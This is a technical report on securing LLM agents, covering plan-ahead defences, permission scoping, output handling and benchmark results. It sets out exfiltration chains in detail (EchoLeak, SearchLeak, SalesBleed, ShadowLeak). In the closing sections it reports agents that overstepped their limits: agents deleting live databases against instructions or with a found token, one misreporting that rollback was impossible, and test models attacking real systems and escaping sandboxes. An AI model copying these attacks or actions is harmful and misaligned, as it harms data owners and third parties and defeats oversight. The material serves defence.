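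Better models therefore seem to lose fewer tasks when they plan ahead, but they can't do much about a policy that forbids what the user asked for. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which these designs exist to prevent. Some of the lost tasks therefore can't be recovered without weakening security, even with a cleverer design.

The protection also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on AgentDojo's median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because FIDES sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. For the shop, a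 few extra cents per email would matter little compared with a fraudulent refund, but a thirtyfold bill might matter.

### PACE and SPILLWAY

Newer designs try to keep the ordinary agent loop and check each call just before it runs. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks. One traces where a call's arguments came from and looks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. The other compares the call's effects with what the user authorised. PACE turns the user's request into a limited permission that specifies the purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and text from the model can't widen it.

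Tracing alone is too strict. In a trial on one model, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 37.4% to zero but also reduced task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also reduced attack success to zero and kept task completion at 64.6%. Li and colleagues therefore tested a version that allows a call tracing would block if the user's request covers it. This recovers much of the lost usefulness, but their proof about separating data paths doesn't apply to those calls. The proof covers only a stricter version, which their results don't include.

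*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) relies on the simpler observation that legitimate targets usually arrive in typed fields, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of a past payment, whereas injected instructions arrive in free text. It allows an action if the user named its target, or if a read-only tool returned the target in a typed field and the target doesn't also appear in free text. A few fixed rules cover cases where the user delegates the choice.

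Before the model reads a tool result, SPILLWAY also removes passages that look like instructions. A small local model can approve some calls that the target check refused, but never one whose target was in the removed text. Without that restriction, the local model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on three fairly small or old models. None of 2,847 standard attacks sent anything to an attacker's target. Without attacks, agents using SPILLWAY completed 52.2% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for unprotected agents, and needed less than one extra model call per task on average. Attacks written by a model trained to write them succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% against an unprotected agent. Some of the removal rules recognise AgentDojo's attack template, which would inflate the result on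 standard attacks, but on one of the models the target check alone also reduced successful attacks to zero.

SPILLWAY's central assumption suits a personal assistant better than the shop. The shop replies to whoever writes in, so a fraudster's address appears in the typed sender field and counts as a legitimate target. SPILLWAY does not guarantee anything about the content of messages to legitimate targets. If a hostile email gets the agent to include Ben's address in its reply, the target check will let the reply through. Only a rule about who may read Ben's address would stop it.

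No single test compares all of these designs. Lim and colleagues did not test CaMeL, but Li and colleagues tested it with current models. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate for the most effective group of attacks, then the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0%; 62.6% | 0.3%; 35.1% | 0%; 59.7% |
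| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8%; 75.7% | 28.1%; 60.0% | 5.1%; 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100%; 73.8% | 36.1%; 57.0% | 8.1%; 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5%; 74.8% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 73.6% |

The AgentDyn row most clearly shows the limits of planning ahead. Many AgentDyn tasks require the agent to learn from a tool result whom to contact, and CaMeL completed none of them with this model.

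CaMeL's 36.1% on AgentDojo is harder to explain, since *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The results may differ because PACE addresses attacks that reach the planning model through tool descriptions, which CaMeL treats as trusted, or because both teams had to adapt CaMeL's code to their own set-up. In the *SecureClaw* test, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the agent loop, completed 59.

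Adaptation can distort a result. In the PACE tests on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, attacks succeeded more often against FIDES than against an agent with no defence, which is hard to attribute to FIDES's labelling rule. These tables are better evidence about particular implementations than about the designs themselves. PACE's lead in completed tasks is large enough to take seriously, but other groups have yet to reproduce it. PACE's resistance to adaptive attacks also needs a larger test. An adaptive search beat the unprotected agent in 21 of 30 cases and PACE in none, but that result is consistent with a true success rate against PACE of up to about 11%.

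### Policies, labels and AI TRiSM

In Raza and colleagues' version of AI TRiSM, fixed menus, advance plans and checks on tool calls belong to application security. In Gartner's layers, the interpreter that allows or denies a call falls under runtime enforcement. The labels that list who may read the data serve the principle of data protection, and producing them is part of information governance.

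Someone has to be responsible for both the policies and the labels. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain its policies, and that users who see too many approval requests may start to accept them all. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that depends on end users thinking about such policies. This matters less for the shop, where one developer can write the refund rule for every customer, than for an assistant whose owner has to configure it alone.

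Labels are often guesses. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. If the shop imports its old tickets with one label that lets all customers read them, a correctly working combining rule will still let the agent send Ben's address to Anna.

CaMeL also checks only one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a rule about a whole task, such as requiring every refund to end with a confirmation to the customer. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks such rules before the program starts. It converts the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which can try again. The method simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan. It also relies on the check at the time of the call to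 enforce rules that depend on actual values, such as a rule that the sender must own the order.

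## Excess permissions and borrowed identity

CaMeL and FIDES control which text may influence a tool call. The shop can also limit the damage by giving its agent less power. If the payment key worked only for the order under discussion, a mistake in the refund policy would cost €40 rather than the price of the shop's largest order. OWASP calls giving an agent more power than it needs excessive agency, and now ranks it third on its list of LLM risks. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as a weakness that allows damaging actions after unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever the cause. The definition covers a simple misreading as well as a hostile email.

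### Three kinds of excess

An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do things its work doesn't require. For example, the shop might get its order lookup from a third-party package that can also edit and delete orders.

Excessive permissions concern the account a tool uses. Even if the shop's developers limit the package to lookups, its database login may still allow deletions, and a bug in the tool could make them available to the agent again.

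An agent has excessive autonomy when it can complete a high-impact action, such as a €900 refund, without an independent check by a person or program.

Different people fix these faults. A developer removes the function, a database administrator restricts the login, and the business decides which refunds need a second check. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's mailbox until a hostile email makes it forward private messages to an attacker. A mail tool that can only read, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. A company that uses two of these measures is still protected if it sets one up wrongly.

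### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's permission and allowed it to overwrite the file.

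The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user could give the compiler a capability for their own files, but had none for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

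The shop's agent recreates the problem if it uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose Anna emails to ask where order 4502 is going, but the order is Ben's. The model requests a lookup, the program sends the query using the service account, and the database allows it because that account can read every order. Anna now has Ben's address, which she could not have looked up on the shop's website. Her email contained no hidden instructions for an injection filter to detect.

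With capabilities, the program would first identify Anna and then create references only to her orders. The lookup tool would accept only those references, so the model could not look up Ben's orders, though it could still choose the wrong one of Anna's.

### The access rule as sets

Let A be the permissions of the agent's account, U those of the user it is serving, and T those the current task needs. An unsafe agent acts with all of A. A safer one acts only with the permissions that all three sets share:

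E = A ∩ U ∩ T

Suppose the shop's account can read 10,000 order records, Anna has placed 40 of those orders, and her email concerns one. An agent with all the account's permissions (A) can read all 10,000. Restricting it to records Anna may also read (A ∩ U) leaves her 40, and restricting it further to what the task needs (A ∩ U ∩ T) leaves one.

Each set guards against a different failure. When Anna asks about Ben's order, T contains that order because the email names it, but U doesn't, so E is empty and the lookup fails. If someone has planted instructions in the delivery note on Anna's lamp order, T keeps the agent from collecting her other 39 records. A limits the agent when the user has more permissions than the agent should have. The shop's owner may be allowed to delete every order, but the agent shouldn't be able to do so just because the owner asks it a question.

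No customer has permission to pay money out of the shop's account, so for refunds U has to mean what the shop owes the customer, for instance the price of an item that arrived damaged within the last 30 days. The rule also depends on knowing who the user is. If the shop accepts a forged sender address, it calculates the sets for Anna and gives a fraudster access to all of her orders.

### Identities, tokens and limits

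OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, advises companies to give each agent an identity separate from any employee's. If the shop's agent logged in as the head of customer service, the shop could not tell from the payment log whether the agent or the manager had made a refund, and it could not block one without locking out the other.

Each task then gets its own credentials. In the approach OpenAI describes, a task token records which agent is working, for whom and for what purpose. The program exchanges it for short-lived tokens that each allow a specific action on a specific resource. For the lamp, these might allow the agent to read order 4417 and refund up to €40 during the next ten minutes, so a thief who stole them would gain little. Since the shop's customers send emails instead of logging in, its software has to match the authenticated sender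 to an account before it creates the task token.

OpenAI recommends that a company be able to both stop an agent and cancel its tokens. Stopping the agent does not cancel tokens that other services have already received, and work already under way can continue after a token is cancelled.

The system that holds the money or data should also check every call, because a valid token doesn't show that a particular action belongs to the task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew the company's expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that it can keep working. The supplier and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract, so only a check against the task would catch the renewal.

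A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call and excludes all others. It works best with narrow tools. If an agent needs to write files, OWASP recommends giving it a function that can only do that, rather than a command line, which could run almost any other command as well. Someone also has to review the list when a tool changes, because an update can add a write function to a read-only connector.

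Read-only access is a sensible default for data, though it doesn't prevent leaks. The equivalent for money is a spending limit. Willison recommends that coding agents see only credentials for accounts that are outside the live system and have strict spending limits. OWASP describes rate limits as a way to reduce damage, not prevent it, and the same applies to the shop's daily cap on refunds.

### Progent: a model writes the rules, code enforces them

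Writing T by hand for every request would be slow. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to read the user's request and draft T as a policy, which is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the new policy with the old one. If C(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

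C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

Otherwise the new policy would allow something the old one didn't, and a person or a preset rule has to approve it.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The agent needs more tools to do this, and expanding the policy to allow them requires approval. When the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to that recipient, which doesn't require approval. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, but it has no effect because no rule allows the agent to send email.

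Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and on ASB, another benchmark, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Both tests used GPT-4o and approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore couldn't stop any expansion, and the results mainly show that the model wrote good policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced them to zero. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to read.

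*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes writing policies by hand, and because a hostile tool result could lead the update step to loosen the limits. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reads the expansions before approving them. Progent also assumes an honest user, so the shop would have to start from its own fixed request, as with CaMeL.

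### CapScope: separate permissions for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope, a design for coding tasks in which several agents share the work. A single policy for the whole task has to allow everything that any of the agents needs. If one agent runs tests and another edits the code, both can edit. Text planted in the test results can then make the testing agent insert a back door, although its job doesn't require changing any code.

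CapScope sets an upper limit on permissions before any agent reads the project's files. A model proposes this limit from the developer's request and the file names alone, and ordinary code validates and freezes it. Each agent then receives only the allowed permissions that its job requires. For example, the agent that runs tests may read files and start the test program, but it cannot write files.

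The experiment combined five small Python repairs, five kinds of place for planted instructions, such as source comments and test output, and four permission schemes. It ran each combination three times, for a total of 300 runs.

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
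| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as deleting everything, while the planted instructions called for ordinary-looking changes to the project. CapScope didn't make the model much better at rejecting those instructions. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the program blocked it in nearly all of them.

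Agents with separate permissions completed at least as many repairs as agents under the shared policy, but they took much longer, partly because some kept retrying a blocked action. The test used one fairly small model, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models, though the gap between 33 and 3 is too large to be chance. CapScope doesn't control what a permitted command does. For example, a test program runs the project's own code, which may be hostile, so the agents still need a sandbox.

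The shop could combine this with the dual-LLM pattern by giving refund permission only to an agent that never sees the email.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one prevents the theft, and Willison considers external communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available to many users in June 2026, restricts it by limiting outgoing network requests.

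Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The shop's agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds.

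Both rules can be too strict when applied literally, because they treat each property as either present or absent. Suppose the access rule limits the agent to Anna's own order and the program sends every reply to Anna. The agent still has private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out, but the only data Anna could steal is her own. Requiring an employee to approve every such reply would take time and prevent very little harm. Meta's exception for reliable validation probably covers this case, but to use it the shop has to judge whether its checks are good enough instead of just counting properties.

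The rules are too lax in other cases. A version of Meta's diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that reads public reviews of the shop and posts replies might have only A and C, but a hostile review could still make it promise everyone a free lamp. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't apply to the vending machine that sold a $100 item for $0.50. The exception for human approval is also weak. In an Anthropic study that Willison discusses, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command when it appeared among their permission requests.

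It can also be hard to tell whether a route for leaking data is closed. According to Willison, Claude's web tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned. Ayush Paul found in 2026 that it would also follow links on pages it had already opened. A hostile site offered a separate link for each letter, and Claude revealed the user's name by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

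Better models might eventually make these rules unnecessary. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, which handles permission requests in place of the user, and none succeeded. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, however, and if they were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job. For now, the rules are useful as a quick first check of a design, but an agent that passes them can still be unsafe.

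### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. The agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told it not to proceed without approval.

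The agent then replied that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Under the access rule, the deletion was in A because the agent's account could delete the live data, and in U because the database was Lemkin's to delete. Checking the user's permissions would therefore not have prevented it. Only T excluded the deletion, and T existed only as an instruction to the model. The Rule of Two would not have helped either, because the agent had sensitive data and could make changes, but could go wrong without any untrustworthy input. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

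Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. But if the agent deletes a table from the development database, Replit applies that change to the live one when the user publishes the app. Before doing so, Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them.

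A similar deletion in April 2026 shows why A has to include every credential an agent can find. A coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent had a problem with its credentials, found another access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the token had broad permissions, the hosting service required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Restricting the agent's own login would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent used a token that belonged to someone else.

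### Who sets the limits, and what they cost

In AI TRiSM, governance covers deciding what an agent may do. The shop's head of customer service would approve T for each kind of email, and would have to approve any other tool before the agent received it. U belongs largely to information governance, which keeps the record of who may see which data. If that record mistakenly assigns Ben's order to Anna, the access rule will let her see it. The runtime layer applies the limits to each call.

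Narrow permissions sometimes make agents less useful. In two of CapScope's 75 runs, the repair failed because the initial limit left out a write permission that the task needed. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can lead people to use less governed tools, such as their personal AI assistants.

The shop can estimate the cost of the access rule fairly easily. Its risk register lists an expected loss of €3,000 a year from leaked addresses. If each email that the rule wrongly blocks takes €3 of staff time, the rule pays for itself as long as it wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 of the 20,000 emails a year, or 5%. Most customers ask about one order of their own, so the actual share is probably lower. The shop can count the blocked emails and loosen the rule where it is clearly wrong, for instance by allowing access to two orders when a customer asks to exchange one for the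 other.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to restrict because its owner requests something different each time and may not know in advance what a task requires. OpenAI recommends that such an agent pause and ask for more authority when it reaches a limit, and that the company grant the extra authority for a limited time. This keeps the agent useful but creates more approval requests for people to read.

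## Model output that is executed or displayed without checks

An agent with narrow permissions can still leak data through the text it produces. Suppose the shop's agent may read only Anna's order, and it writes a summary of her complaint that an employee opens in a web browser. If the summary contains an image whose URL includes Anna's home address, the browser sends her home address to whoever runs the image's server. The leak happens because the page displays the model's text as if the shop's developers had written it, even though the agent made no forbidden tool call.

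OWASP calls this improper output handling and ranks it tenth on its 2026 list of LLM risks. Any program that receives a model's output should treat it like text from a stranger, since a stranger's email may have shaped it. The shop can't clean the output once and then use it anywhere, because the check has to suit the program that receives it. An apostrophe can end a value in a database command, and the character `<` can begin a command on a web page, but each is usually harmless in the other place.

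### Four receivers

A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes. The shop might add one so that its agent can calculate partial refunds. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a similar web application that turns visitors' maths problems into code and runs it. A visitor could word a problem so that the model writes code to encrypt the connected database or return its contents. Escaping and placeholders don't help, because the tool is meant to run the model's code. Searching the code for dangerous commands is unreliable, since a program can do the same thing in many ways.

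The code should therefore run in a sandbox that contains no credentials, has no network access and holds only the data needed for the calculation. The program should also limit the code's running time and delete the sandbox afterwards. For refunds, the shop could avoid the problem by letting the model choose from a few formulas that the shop's developers wrote.

A database may receive a single value from the model or a whole query. If the model supplies only an order number, a parameterised query prevents it from changing the command. The number could still belong to Ben's order, so the query needs a second condition:

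`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The model supplies the first value, and the program takes the second from its own record of who sent the email.

Some applications have the model write the complete query, for instance so that a manager can ask about sales in plain language. Placeholders can't protect these applications, because the model decides the structure of the command. A hostile or mistaken query could read every customer's address or delete a table. The database itself has to restrict access, for example through a read-only login that can read sales figures but not names or addresses.

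A web page can contain scripts as well as text. If a hostile email gets the model to put a script in its summary, the employee's browser may run it with the employee's login. Escaping prevents this by replacing characters that have a special meaning. For example, the program turns `<` into `&lt;`, so the browser displays the character instead of acting on it.

To format text, many chat pages convert the model's output from Markdown (a simple notation for headings, links and images) into HTML, the language of web pages. The program should check the finished HTML and keep only elements on a short list of harmless ones. A content security policy (CSP) adds a second barrier by listing the sites from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content.

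A network request can carry data out in its address, including the host name, even if no response comes back. Before a computer connects to a host, it looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore read data in the host name even if a firewall blocks the connection itself. A host name can be about 250 characters long, which is enough for most postal addresses.

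An outbound allowlist checks requests by blocking lookups and connections to any destination the shop has not approved. It should also block private network addresses that the agent does not need, because a model can be led to request a page from the shop's internal systems.

The allowlist has to apply wherever the request starts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from the user's Gmail account. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might not have shown it. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025.

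### From code execution to data leaks

In an early study, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues found these faults in real applications. They looked for flaws that allow remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider runs code on an application's server. They scanned the source code of frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build LLM applications, for paths that could lead to code execution, then tested live applications with automated prompts.

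*A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. Twelve allowed code execution, and one allowed an outsider to read or write arbitrary files. Of the 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to code execution and one to SQL injection. That share is high, but it depends on which applications were chosen, since one that never runs model-written code can't have the most common flaw. The framework flaws probably mattered more, because every application built on a faulty framework can inherit the fault.

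Researchers have since found many ways to steal data through displayed output. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

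### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending one email. The attack, called EchoLeak, needed no click from the employee, who only had to ask Copilot a question that led its search to return the email. Ravia (2025) explains how the attack passed each safeguard in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

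| Link in the chain | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's search returns an outsider's email | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned AI |
| The model reads the email together with internal data | No effective separation | The email could refer to anything else in the model's input |
| The model puts internal data into an outside web address | A filter that removes outside links | The filter missed some less common ways of writing a link in Markdown |
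| The browser loads that address as an image | A CSP that lists approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it received |

The third step of the attack was the best one to block. If Copilot's page had never displayed an outside address written by the model, as a link or an image, the data would have stayed in the answer the employee was reading. Blocking only images would have left the one-click version working, which Ravia's team had built first. Blocking the Teams service would have stopped the final version, but the team had already found a SharePoint service that forwarded requests in the same way if the employee accepted an invitation.

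In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assess which defences would have stopped each step. They ran no experiments, but their results table lists their predictions that a strict CSP would stop the automatic leak and that keeping outside emails away from internal data would not. They contradict the second prediction in their text, where they argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The argument in the text is more convincing, because an email can't make the model leak data that isn't in its input. However, employees often need answers that combine outside emails with internal data, such as whether a supplier's offer fits the budget.

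Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June, about five months after the researchers reported it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The attack started with prompt injection, but the public record, which GCVE reproduces, classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses, which is an ordinary output-handling fault.

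According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began to remove embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from content arriving from outside. That makes an attack harder, but the model can still write a link that wasn't in the email, so its output still needs to be checked.

A related leak, SearchLeak, appeared in the same product in June 2026. The Next Web reports that this one needed a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. TechRadar lists its three parts as instructions carried in a web address, a timing flaw in how the page displayed HTML, and a CSP bypass that used Microsoft's search engine Bing to forward the request. Bing served much the same purpose as Teams had a year earlier, so an approved domain isn't necessarily a safe destination. Microsoft has fully mitigated SearchLeak.

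### SalesBleed

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes SalesBleed, a chain of flaws that the security company Zenity published in September. Each step used a normal feature of the product:

1. An outsider fills in a public web form for potential customers, which creates a sales record.
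2. An Agentforce agent processes the record and follows instructions hidden in it.
3. The agent uses its query tool to collect other companies' names and the sizes of their deals.
4. The data leaves through DNS lookups, without anyone clicking a link.

The DNS method evaded Trusted URLs, a Salesforce control against such leaks that removes links to sites a company hasn't approved. Salesforce had begun enforcing it for agents after ForcedLeak, an earlier leak from Agentforce that became public in September 2025. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Ravia describing ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

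Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed the bypass on 18 August, which blocked the fourth step of the attack. Limiting the query tool would have stopped the attack at an earlier step. An agent that processes one potential customer's form seldom needs to read every account, and if it could read only that record, the attacker would have received only their own text. Zenity points out that the same instructions could have asked for anything the tool could reach. The fix doesn't limit the tool's access, so a company that uses Agentforce should still check which records each agent can query.

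In both EchoLeak and SalesBleed, a filter checked the text of an address, but another component acted on the address in a way the filter wasn't designed to handle. A list of forbidden formats will always be vulnerable to this. It is safer not to let the model choose the address.

### Typed outputs and what they miss

A typed output schema defines the fields that the model may return and the values each one accepts. The shop could require this format for every damage claim:

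```
order_id   integer
decision   refund, replace or ask_staff
amount     number from 0 to 50
message    plain text, at most 600 characters
```

The program rejects anything that doesn't fit the schema and builds the reply from the fields that do. The model can't add a recipient or an attachment, because the schema has no field for either. If the customer needs a link to track a parcel, the program creates it from the parcel number in the shop's database. Creating links this way would have stopped EchoLeak's method, in which the model wrote the web address itself.

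A schema checks the form of a value, not whether the value is true or whether this customer is allowed to access it. If Anna's lamp is order 4417 and the model returns 4502, which is Ben's order, the schema accepts it because it is an integer. A field for web addresses would accept the address used in EchoLeak because it was correctly formed.

The `message` field is the weakest part because its 600 characters can hold Ben's full address. Restricting it to plain text removes scripts and images, but many mail programs turn anything that looks like a web address into a link. The shop's program should also remove web addresses from the message, then add its own links.

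Reddy and Gujral suggest scanning output for passwords, personal data and long strings that look random. A scanner can recognise a payment key by its format, but it has to compare a postal address with the order to detect that it belongs to the wrong customer. The shop can make that comparison, but it has no similar check for a sentence that hints at what Ben bought. The only way to prevent that leak is to keep Ben's data out of the model's input.

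A sandbox has a similar limit. It can stop a program from reading the payment key, but if the program miscalculates a refund as €39, the sandbox will still return that amount. The result is still untrusted data, and the payment code has to check it like any other amount.

An outbound allowlist's protection depends on how carefully its destinations are chosen. The shop's agent needs to reach its model provider, the payment service, the courier and the mail server, so the list should contain their exact host names. Microsoft's list of approved image sites used wildcards that covered every host under the Teams domain, and one of those hosts forwarded requests. For each entry, the shop should ask whether an outsider could receive what the agent sends there. The mail server's job is to deliver messages to outsiders, so the program has to fix the recipient of each reply.

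### A network limit that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that some of its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text. All the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

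Anthropic counts four incidents, involving four models and seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and called the conduct misaligned. It found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were reckless, because they were willing to cause harm to finish the task.

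The change was based partly on experiments. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

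An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also notes that the models were running without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

Better judgement in the model is a poor substitute for a closed network. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That is a large improvement, but a network block would have applied in every run, regardless of what the model inferred. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

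The sentence in the prompt may have made matters worse, because it falsely described the environment and gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to word such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Tests run without internet access by default, and someone must verify the configuration before each test. Keys for the model's own service stay outside the test environment.

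Isolation can fail too. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review after this disclosure, and admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, and moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes. It also now uses its own models more often to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

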